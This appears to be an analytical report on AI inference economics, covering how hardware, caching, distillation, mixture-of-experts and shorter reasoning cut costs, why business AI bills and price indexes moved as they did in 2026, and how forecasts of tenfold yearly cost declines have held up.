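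Caching reduces computation when a model receives the same text again. An AI coding agent sends its growing history to the model at every step, and a provider that has stored the intermediate results does not have to recompute them. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) tested this in *AgentX*, for the research firm SemiAnalysis, by replaying recorded coding sessions. In their tests of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. On a server with B300 chips handling 384 sessions, the chips' fast memory already held the results for 91% of the input. On a server with B200 chips, which have less memory, the figure was 73% with about half as many sessions, and the results for nearly another 20% came from slower memory.

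In one configuration of another model, requests often went to a chip that did not hold their history, so the server reused only 29% of its input when 96% was possible, and throughput fell by 40%. The storage company WEKA points out in *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) that such chips look busy but are repeating old work. A provider that already reuses more than 90% of its input has little to gain from raising that share.

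Speculative decoding speeds up the slow stage in which the model generates tokens one at a time. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, reading its parameters only once. The main model keeps the tokens that match its own predictions. According to Epoch AI, good implementations triple decoding speed at a fixed batch size, but total throughput rises only 1.6- to 2-fold because prefill gets no faster.

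The gain from speculative decoding partly overlaps with the gain from batching. Both techniques spread each reading of the parameters over more tokens, so a provider with very large batches has less to gain from speculative decoding. Epoch AI thinks most large providers already use it. Better draft models could still help a little, but a provider can get the larger gain from adopting the technique only once.

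### Smaller models, fewer active parameters, fewer bits

Gundlach and colleagues explain that a token's cost depends largely on how many parameters the model uses to process it, because both arithmetic and memory traffic grow with that number. Developers can reduce the number by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large model's outputs. Once a frontier model can write good step-by-step solutions, developers can train cheaper models on them.

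Developers can repeat distillation with each new frontier model as the teacher, but it can shrink a model with a given ability only so far. Epoch AI expects that models below some size can't be strong general agents, however developers train them. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Nobody knows the minimum size for a given task. The MIT price data do not isolate the effect of distillation, although it may be the largest item in the algorithmic remainder.

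A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic to about a thirtieth of what a conventional, "dense" model of the same total size would need. The saving in memory is much smaller because the provider still has to store every expert. The tokens in a large batch together use almost all of the experts, so the chips still have to read nearly the whole model.

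In the MIT data, mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at moderate and high scores, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an expert must be a certain minimum size to be useful. They caution that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gain from the architecture. Most of the saving comes from the initial switch to mixture-of-experts. Another tenfold cut in Kimi's arithmetic would leave it with about 3 billion active parameters per token, which would probably lower its quality.

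Lower precision means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 500 at 4 bits, so a chip can read the 4-bit version four times as fast. Chips that support 4-bit arithmetic also perform more operations per second. Quality can suffer, which is why the benchmark behind NVIDIA's DeepSeek R1 result required at least 99% of the model's 16-bit accuracy. This source has the clearest limit of all, because only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1, and each is likely to reduce accuracy more than the last.

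### Shorter reasoning

A model can also reach the same answer with fewer tokens. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each scored roughly 27% on FrontierMath. o4-mini, released in April 2025, needed about 43 million output tokens for the whole test at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2, released that December, needed about 5 million at its low setting. The token count fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 cost more per token.

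That rate, about fivefold a year, is large for a single source, but it combines the effects of shorter reasoning and a more capable underlying model. It also cannot continue indefinitely, because a task such as fixing a large program involves reading files, running tests and writing code, which use tokens however concisely the model reasons. The most room for further savings is probably in newly solved problems, where models still use many tokens on false starts.

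### New chips and the Inference Performance Index

Chips have the longest record of steady improvement. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar rises by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), based on the theoretical peak performance of the chips bought each quarter divided by what buyers paid. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also works out at roughly 49% a year. At that rate, chips alone would take almost six years to cut costs tenfold. But performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

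Peak performance is a poor guide to inference performance because chips often wait for memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which uses a chip's speed, memory, links to other chips and support for low-precision arithmetic to estimate how many agent requests it can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian account of the results, describes the standard workload as a request with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. By this measure, one GB300 matches eight H200s, which are from NVIDIA's earlier Hopper generation.

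Nine days later, Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, while its peak capacity for 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips explain most of the gap. They supplied about 73% of the inference capacity but only half of the peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

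Capacity grew mainly because companies bought far more chips, so the 4.6 does not measure a fall in cost. The ratio of the two growth rates, about 1.8, is more relevant because it shows how much better suited to agents an average unit of computing power became in a year. It does not measure price either, since chips that serve agents well may also cost more. But it suggests that the MIT group's hardware factor is too low for agentic work, and that some of the apparent algorithmic progress there is really better memory and networking.

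The index doesn't account for software quality, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the throughput the index predicted. Li also expects growth in capacity per chip to slow, from a factor of eight between the H200 and the GB300 to about 2.2 between the GB300 and Vera Rubin.

### Promised savings and independent tests

NVIDIA's own figures are much larger. *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (IT-Online, 2026) relays the company's claim that GB300 systems cut the cost per token by up to 35 times compared with Hopper. NVIDIA also reports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on AgentPerf, a test by Artificial Analysis.

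The SemiAnalysis tests support a large gain, but a smaller and less uniform one. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 gave 12 times as much performance per dollar as Hopper's H100 on Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model. But on DeepSeek V4 Pro with few simultaneous users, the Hopper H200 was competitive per dollar with the newer B200. Under heavy load, the H200 fell behind because it ran out of memory. New chips could thus cut a provider's costs by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a factor of ten, depending on the model and how busy the service is.

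NVIDIA's 35-fold figure, which the company drew from earlier SemiAnalysis data, may be accurate, but it applies to services that need very fast responses. An older chip can meet a demanding speed target only by serving very few users at once, which sharply raises its cost per token and can make the ratio between two generations very large. "Up to" in such claims usually refers to these high-speed services, and few customers need that speed for all their work.

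ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* (2026) reports NVIDIA's preliminary result that the next-generation Vera Rubin delivers more than ten times the GB300's throughput per watt on Kimi K3 at the same response speed. Li's 2.2-fold estimate is per chip and for a different workload, so the two figures do not strictly conflict, but 2.2 seems the safer starting point for forecasting average costs.

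Competing chips may cut inference costs as much as new chip generations do. In a comparison that EconoTimes reported, Amazon's Trainium3 cost $1.05 an hour, against $2.31 for the GB300, and produced up to 2.28 times as much output per dollar when running GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. But it was slower to respond. Nine in ten requests got their first token within 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds on the GB300.

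### Thinner profit margins

SemiAnalysis also estimated the margin a provider would earn by selling GLM-5.3 at its developer's list price. *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026) reports margins of 53% on the GB300 and 73.5% on Trainium3, assuming the chips are 60% busy. A provider with margin m can divide its price by at most 1 / (1 − m) before it makes a loss. That is a factor of 2.1 at 53% and 3.8 at 73.5%. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's margin on its GPT models is about 50%, which would allow one halving of the price.

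These are ceilings, and a company that also has to pay for training its next model can't stay near them for long. Chipmakers could also cut their margins. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300, but the TPU figure counts only what Google pays to have the chip made, while the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's profit. If competition forced NVIDIA to charge less, inference would become cheaper without any new technology, though again only once.

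### Physical and financial limits

Memory is the most persistent technical limit. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing performance had doubled every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, had doubled only every 4.1 years. More recently, the GB300 has 50% more 4-bit computing power and about 50% more memory than the GB200, but the same bandwidth. This may be why Quilici and colleagues found that the closely related B300 and B200 had quite similar performance per dollar, with most of the difference coming from the B300's larger memory. Trainium3 has only about 17% of the GB300's peak 4-bit computing power but 60% of its bandwidth, and its throughput was still slightly higher.

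Supply problems limit how many chips are running without changing how efficient each chip is. Manufacturers mount memory and processors together in a step called advanced packaging, so a shortage of packaging or memory holds back output even when processors are plentiful. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that inference capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. When demand grows faster than capacity, prices can rise even as providers' costs fall.

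The price of electricity also has little effect on the cost of inference. If a chip and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 16 cents an hour, or about 7% of the GB300's $2.31 an hour. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the cost of a token by only about 7%. Getting power is harder than paying for it, since a data centre can't serve tokens without a grid connection. That is why Artificial Analysis made agents per megawatt the main result of its AgentPerf test.

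The cost of capital has a moderate effect. If a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server, and is paid off in equal instalments over four years, it costs about $1.61 an hour at 5% interest and about $2.00 at 15%, an increase of 24%. Writing the chip off over three years instead of four, because better ones have made it obsolete, raises the hourly cost at 5% interest by 30%. Neither change would cancel a tenfold technical gain, but expensive finance could stop companies from replacing old chips, which would delay the gains from new ones.

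### Fast decline or slowing?

The argument that inference costs will keep falling fast is that much of the hardware's capacity still goes unused. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real tests, chips achieved about 65% of their theoretical computing speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth. Some of that loss comes from unavoidable communication between chips, but software engineers are clearly recovering part of it. NVIDIA reports that software made the GB200 up to five times faster in four months for fast-response workloads. New model designs could also help. Some layers of Qwen3.5 keep a fixed-size memory instead of a cache that grows with every token, which reduces the memory bandwidth needed for long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues mention diffusion language models, which write many tokens in parallel, as another possibility.

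However, several of the largest recent gains can't be repeated, because providers have already moved to mixture-of-experts models, 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding. The next generation of chips also looks like a smaller improvement than the last. Small models have less room to shrink, which may partly explain why prices at the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold a year in the MIT data.

Known sources could still supply most of another tenfold fall in inference costs. Doubling the real efficiency of chips, halving the length of reasoning and moving to Vera Rubin would together cut costs 8.8-fold (2 × 2 × 2.2), before allowing for the price of the new chips. How long a tenfold fall takes depends mostly on algorithms. If they keep cutting costs threefold a year while chips improve by 49% a year, costs fall about 4.5-fold a year and a tenfold fall takes 18 months. If algorithmic progress slows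 to half that pace, measured in log points, it takes almost two and a half years. With chips alone, it takes nearly six years. A second tenfold fall would need new algorithmic ideas, or smaller models than anyone has yet shown to be sufficient, so it will probably take longer than the first.

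## Why can bills and prices rise while the cost of a given result falls?

Companies' AI bills rose steeply in 2025, even though the cost of any given result was falling. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that the average business spent 13 times as much on tokens in January 2026 as a year earlier, and that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Ramp provides corporate cards, so it can see what many American companies pay. Their bills depend on the price per token, the number of tokens per task and the number of tasks, but fixed-performance cost doesn't reflect the number of tasks.

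Much of the extra use comes from agents, which work through a task in many steps. The journalist Derek Thompson cites SemiAnalysis data showing that a typical agent job uses 96,000 tokens before it produces an answer. At $1 per million tokens, that job costs almost 10 cents, while a chat that uses 1,000 tokens costs a tenth of a cent. A company that replaced such chats with agent jobs would need the price per token to fall 96-fold to pay the same for each request.

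### Each new record costs more to run

Gundlach and colleagues, who measured the falling cost of fixed scores, also tracked the cost of running the best model available at each date. On their three benchmarks, this cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They use a hypothetical case to show how both trends can occur together. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much inference, the best model costs 10 times as much to run as its predecessor.

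Suppose the top-scoring model on a benchmark costs $100 to run. If the cost of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold in a year, another model will then match that score for $10 to $20. Meanwhile, the new top-scoring model costs $300 to $1,800. Someone who insists on the best model then pays 15 to 180 times as much as someone content with last year's best score.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending. They fitted the trend in scores over time, then fitted it again with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the yearly gain dropped from 1.30 to 0.68 logits, so about half of the progress was associated with more expensive inference. The share was about a fifth for SWE-bench Verified and 15% for OTIS Mock AIME. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning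 improved mathematics and programming without directly making inference more expensive.

The estimate of half is uncertain. When the study included only the models that set records on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost did not change the trend. But there were only seven such models, and their costs rose over time, so a regression can hardly separate the effect of cost from that of time. The larger group of 53 data points is better evidence, but it shows a correlation, and some of the expensive models may have scored well for reasons other than cost.

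List prices show a similar split between old and new abilities. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 prices and sorted the models into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but flagship prices did not decline steadily. The sample is small, and the tiers are partly defined by price, so a flagship that became cheap would leave its tier. Still, one would expect this pattern if developers kept charging roughly the same for their best model while improving it.

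### What the 2026 price indexes measure

An effective price is total spending divided by total tokens. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the effective price for American businesses at $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents in early September. Ramp seems to have revised the series since. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports a peak of $1.22 in late February and a 48% fall by late October. The series covers business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so it leaves out most of the switching to open-weight models.

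Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index, which weights prices by volume, does include that switching. Despite its name, it tracks a price per million tokens, not total expenditure. Phillips reports that it fell from $2.07 in late May to less than $1 in October.

The steepest fall was on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its token volume rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold between January and late November 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), a Taiwanese account of a MarketWatch story. These figures imply an 83% fall in the average price per token. The data firm YipitData describes OpenRouter's users as probably price-sensitive and quick to switch to cheaper models, so a typical company is unlikely to have saved as much. According to YipitData, the average price had fallen only about 15% by the end of March,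 so most of the drop came later in the year.

| Series | What it averages | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp | What US businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens | Down 41%, March to September 2026 |
| Silicon Data | Token prices weighted by volume, including open-weight models | Down 54%, May to October 2026 |
| OpenRouter | Spending per token on one developer platform | Down 83%, January to November 2026 |
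| Chip rental | The price of an hour's use of a chip | Up during 2026 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Prices of Chinese model services, adjusted for billing method | Up 98%, second half of 2025 to 2026 |

The first three series can all move without any model's price changing. Ramp lists what businesses paid for individual models in April, including $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.40 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A company that sends half its tokens to each pays an average of 70 cents per million. Moving to 80% Haiku lowers that average by 26%, to 52 cents, while moving to 80% Opus raises it by 26%, to 88 cents. Fixed-performance cost is the same in all three cases because the cheapest way to reach any given score hasn't changed.

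This happened on a large scale in 2026. Frontier models' share of the tokens in Ramp's data fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by early September, and some businesses told Ramp they had made cheaper models the company-wide default. A shift toward frontier models can raise the average price for a while. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that Anthropic's effective price jumped when it launched Fable 5 in March and OpenAI's jumped when it launched Sol in July, but that both jumps faded.

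Caching can lower the average price per token, and any index based on it, while a customer's bill rises. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that agents' long sessions contain many cached tokens. If fresh tokens cost $2 per million and cached ones a tenth of that, a chat with 1,000 fresh tokens costs 0.2 cents. An agent session with 10,000 fresh tokens and 90,000 cached ones costs 3.8 cents, or 19 times as much. Its average price is 38 cents per million tokens, 81% less than the chat's.

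Companies also cut prices. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that OpenAI halved its prices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September and that Anthropic significantly cut prices for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, lead economist Ara Kharazian attributes the fall in the average mainly to price declines at the frontier. None of the indexes separates price cuts from the changing mix, so they are poor evidence for any particular rate of technical progress.

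Ramp's April list also shows how far buyers are from the cheapest option. Its most expensive model, at $2.31, was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Businesses that still used it paid over 60% more per token than those using GPT-5.5. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said the company would like to stop counting tokens and charge business customers for completed work. That would make cost per task the advertised price and remove much of the confusion.

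### Chip rents and Chinese prices went up

Companies that don't own enough AI chips rent them by the hour. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that these rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, and concludes that the industry is charging less than its costs and that the gap is growing. But if rent rises by 30% and better software doubles the number of tokens a chip serves in an hour, the rental cost per token falls by 35%. Higher rents do suggest that chips are scarce, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that demand for tokens was growing faster than the capacity to serve them.

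In China, the average domestic token price nearly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to findings by CAICT, a government research institute, reported in Global Times (2026). Typical foreign models launched since the start of 2026 averaged 117.8 yuan on the same basis, still 8.7 times as much as the Chinese ones. Daily use in China reached about 500 trillion tokens in June, almost four times the December level.

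Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that customers were paying for models that solve more problems. If so, this is another change in the mix, and the cost of a result that Chinese models could already deliver in 2025 may still have fallen. Wang also said the market had moved from "burning cash to win customers" to earning money through service, which would mean that some of the rise came from the end of a subsidy. The average doesn't show how much each explanation contributed, because it doesn't track models of constant quality.

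### When do cheaper tokens raise total spending?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine made coal use more efficient. Fortune (2026) reported in June that an economist was using this "Jevons paradox" to explain why AI would keep costing companies more. Whether a lower price raises total spending depends on price elasticity, the percentage rise in use that goes with a one percent fall in price. If elasticity is a constant e, use is proportional to P^(−e), where P is the price, and spending, which is price times use, is proportional to P^(1−e). A fall in price therefore raises spending if e is above 1 and reduces it if e is below 1.

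The Taiwanese report gives OpenRouter's own elasticities, which fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter of 2026 and to 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to late November. The table shows the effect of halving prices at each elasticity. Its last row uses an estimate by Lisk (2026), who analysed weekly OpenRouter data at New York University.

| Elasticity | Use after prices halve | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
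| 5.5 | 45 times as much | 23 times as much |
| 1.6 | 3.0 times | Up 52% |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | Up 15% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 times | Unchanged |
| 0.78 | 1.7 times | Down 14% |

OpenRouter's elasticity in late 2026 was thus still just high enough for spending to rise as tokens got cheaper. Over the whole period, the number of tokens rose 44-fold and the price fell 83%, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 2.2.

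These ratios probably exaggerate the effect of price. Use of OpenRouter also grew because developers released better models, new customers arrived and agents used more tokens per task, and a simple ratio doesn't separate those causes from cheaper tokens. In the Chinese figures, prices doubled and use almost quadrupled, so the same calculation would imply that raising prices makes people buy more.

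Studies designed to isolate the effect of price find smaller elasticities. A paper by the economist Demirer gives preliminary short-run values just above 1 and concludes that the scope for a Jevons effect is limited. Lisk's estimate of 0.78 measures how use of one product responds to a change in its own price. The whole market's elasticity should be lower, because some of the extra use of a cheaper product comes from its rivals. Over several years it could be higher, as companies build products that make sense only when tokens are cheap.

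OpenAI discounted two of its models, Terra and Luna, on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. With that increase, spending on Luna would have risen unless the discount was more than 93%. But most of the market share that OpenAI gained came from other developers, so total use across the market rose much less. OpenAI's revenue could therefore rise after a price cut even if the industry's total fell.

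Ramp's data for businesses also point to an elasticity close to 1. UA.News reports that token spending rose by 42% in July but by only 1.5% over August and September. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found a 1.65% rise in October spending and a 21% fall in the price per million tokens over the latest month. If both figures describe roughly the same purchases, token use grew by about 29%, which gives an elasticity of 1.1. Two or three months of data are weak evidence, especially as a few large customers can easily move the total. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies.

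The investor Tomasz Tunguz offers some evidence on the other side in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (2026). He contrasts Ramp's customers, whose token use rose 11.1-fold while their spending rose 4.7-fold, with Anthropic, whose sales grew 13.6-fold. But Anthropic was also winning customers at the time, so its sales are a poor measure of how the whole market responds to price. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

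Most business use of AI still seems to follow employees' working hours, although optimists expect autonomous agents to provide the missing demand by working day and night. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, and Kharazian looked for such agents by comparing token use on different days of the week. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. This makes it unlikely that autonomous agents already account for a large part of demand, but it can't rule out growth in their use, because weekday use could be growing even faster.

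### Do reasoning models impose a lasting cost?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the shift towards reasoning models creates a lasting economic burden, and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI summarized and replied to his argument in February 2026. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, so $100 million of training adds one cent to each of 10 billion answers, or a tenth of a cent to each of 100 billion. Inference costs the same for every answer, however many people use the model. Ord thinks reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs well, so someone has to pay for those outputs each time to get the gains.

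Ord also argues that reinforcement learning uses computing power inefficiently, based on charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so matching the gain from inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training. If this is right, developers can't easily avoid high inference costs by training models more.

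Denain accepts that hard tasks often need more steps and that spending more on inference frequently beats spending more on reinforcement learning. His main objection is that Ord's cost data include only models that were among the best when they were released. He roughly estimates that the cost of reaching the same level of performance then falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If a complex job costs $50,000 when AI can first do it, the price could fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the faster rate, or to $2,000 after two years at the slower rate. Denain cautions that the decline may slow.

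He also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts have few data points, and better training methods can change the slope. In one study, at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. Even if the quoted scores are taken literally, a gain of 33 points from each hundredfold increase in training implies that matching a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times as much training, less than half of Ord's figure.

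Denain has the better case on cost for any fixed task, because the measured cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has been falling. Ord's argument applies better to a customer who always wants the newest ability and so faces the 3- to 18-fold yearly rise that Gundlach and colleagues report at the frontier. Both kinds of demand are important. Frontier models took 69.5% of AI spending in Kharazian's October data, even though companies had been moving routine work to cheaper models.

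### Could prices below cost go back up?

Some of the low prices may not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving the models, and that private lenders cover the difference. If those lenders pulled out, the companies that depend on them would have to charge more or close.

Large operating losses alone do not show that this is happening across the industry, because they also include the costs of research, training and staff. OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion in a single quarter, and Anthropic's was $567 million, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Freedom Bunker, but a company can lose billions while earning a profit on every token. SemiAnalysis's estimate of a 53% margin for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at list price suggests that at least some cheap models cover their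 serving costs. PitchBook's claim is more plausible for the cheapest offers than for the market average.

If providers stopped charging less than their costs, prices would probably rise once and then resume falling. A provider that charges half of what it costs to serve a model would have to double its price to break even. If recent progress in algorithms and chips continued, its costs would fall 4.5-fold a year, and the price could return to the old subsidised level in five and a half months. A forecast based on the subsidised price would therefore predict a tenfold fall five and a half months too early.

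The cost of a given score would rise only if every provider offering that score at the old price raised its price or withdrew. Open-weight models make that less likely, although companies that host them on rented chips would have to cover higher rents. Customers also have some power to resist price increases. Kharazian says businesses negotiating contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are in the stronger position and often get discounts. He expects growing competition from SpaceXAI to put more pressure on both companies' prices.

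## How have predictions of falling AI costs turned out?

Predictions that the cost of a given level of AI performance would fall about tenfold a year have held up well. Appenzeller (2024) proposed that rate in *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in November 2024, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same rate three months later. Later measurements showed declines of 5- to 13-fold a year. Commentators who expected AI to become more expensive were right about companies' bills, but token prices in the United States fell steeply soon afterwards. Studies of other technologies suggest that two years of accurate predictions are fairly weak evidence about the next five.

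### The forecasts in common units

Appenzeller tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 GPT-3 was the only model that scored 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small version of Meta's Llama reached the same score for 6 cents, a 1,000-fold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold a year. These prices are per token, so they leave out any change in the number of tokens a model needs.

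Altman's essay *Three Observations*, from February 2025, also puts the fall at about tenfold every 12 months. That rule has turned out better than the essay's example, a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Epoch AI's prices for these models, $37.50 and $7.50 per million tokens, show only a fivefold drop, or about fourfold a year. Altman may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper model from July 2024.

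In July 2025 Altman went further, telling a Federal Reserve conference that the cost of each "unit of intelligence" had fallen more than tenfold in each of the previous five years (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). That would be at least a 100,000-fold fall since mid-2020. There is little price data to check the early part of that period because OpenAI didn't fully release GPT-3 until more than a year after it began.

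Altman has also suggested that systems at the level of GPT-5.2 could be roughly 100 times cheaper to run by the end of 2027, according to IT Brief UK. He was speaking at a meeting with developers, which Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) dates to 26 January 2026. That leaves 23 months, so the cost would have to fall about 11-fold a year.

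The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in March that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. In August, it forecast that the inference cost of an agentic workflow, or agent job, will increase more than fivefold through 2028. The table converts all five forecasts into yearly rates, treating the August forecast as running from its publication to the end of 2028. Log points are the natural logarithm of the factor by which the cost changes each year.

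| Forecast | Quantity | Change per year | Log points per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appenzeller, November 2024 | Price per token at a fixed score | 10-fold fall | 2.30 |
| Altman, February 2025 | Cost of using a given level of AI | 10-fold fall | 2.30 |
| Altman, January 2026 | Cost of running systems at GPT-5.2's level | 11-fold fall | 2.39 |
| Gartner, March 2026 | Provider cost for a trillion-parameter model | At least a 1.6-fold fall | 0.46 |
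| Gartner, August 2026 | Inference cost of an agentic workflow | At least a 2-fold rise | 0.68 (rise) |

### Why Gartner's rate is so much lower

Gartner's forecast of a fall of over 90% in five years means that the cost drops at least tenfold, or by an average factor of at least 10^(1/5) ≈ 1.6 a year. That minimum is almost exactly the rate of Moore's law, which Altman's essay gives as a doubling every 18 months. The forecast doesn't contradict a 13-fold yearly fall, because it holds the size of the model fixed, whereas Epoch AI and Appenzeller hold its performance fixed.

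A trillion-parameter model built in 2030 should be far more capable than one built in 2025. A customer who only wants the 2025 level of performance will be able to use a smaller model, and Gartner's figure leaves out that saving. Appenzeller gives an idea of its size, noting that a model with 1 billion parameters could beat a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier. That is a 5.6-fold reduction in size each year. If the cost of a token were proportional to the number of parameters, the two sources of savings would multiply:

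5.6 (smaller models) × 1.6 (cheaper to run at a given size) ≈ 9-fold a year

This calculation is rough, since cost isn't strictly proportional to size and models can't keep shrinking at that pace. But it shows that a forecast of 1.6-fold and a measurement of around tenfold can both be right.

Gartner's minimum is also quite cautious. If the performance per dollar of chips keeps rising by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, chips alone will cut costs by 86%, or 7.3-fold, in five years. Better model design, busier chips and specialised hardware, which Gartner also expects to help, would need to cut costs only another 1.4-fold to reach the minimum. One reason for caution is that many providers will still be using older chips. Gartner modelled both the newest chips and a mix of the available ones, and costs were considerably higher with the mix.

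Tasks may not get cheaper even if tokens do, because agents use more tokens. Gartner estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times more tokens per task than a standard chatbot. If the cost per token falls tenfold by 2030, an agent's task will then cost 0.5 to 3 times what a chatbot's task cost in 2025. Gartner also expects providers to pass on only some of the savings to customers.

### How the tenfold rule has done

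A tenfold yearly fall compounds to 100-fold over the two years since Appenzeller's article. The fall would be 169-fold at the 13-fold yearly rate that Roodman and Bye report, and between 25- and 100-fold at the 5- to 10-fold rate of Gundlach and colleagues. The tenfold rule therefore overestimated the fall by a factor of four at most, and may have slightly underestimated it. A forecast based on Moore's law would have been only a 2.5-fold fall, too small by a factor of at least ten.

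Both measured series include months before the forecast, so they test it imperfectly. Appenzeller also used some of the same price history as later researchers, so some agreement was to be expected. The strongest evidence is the drop in costs during 2025 and 2026, which includes GPT-5.6 Luna matching o3's score at about 1/700 of the cost.

The rule has probably done worse on Appenzeller's own low threshold. A further 100-fold fall would cut the price of a GPT-3-level model from 6 cents to 0.06 cents per million tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices in the lowest band of scores fell only 1.7-fold a year, which would put the price at about 2 cents by now. They used a different test, but Epoch AI also found that costs fall more slowly once a score is a few years old.

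Appenzeller had warned that the decline might slow, partly because providers could not keep reducing the number of bits used to store each parameter. That limit is real, but other savings have so far made up for it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks, PYMNTS reports, and OpenAI's 80% cut was for its small model Luna. This counts against another view in Appenzeller's article, that the leading developers seemed willing to give up the cheap end of the market and concentrate on their best models.

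The warning from Epoch AI in 2025 that the steepest falls might not last has held up better.

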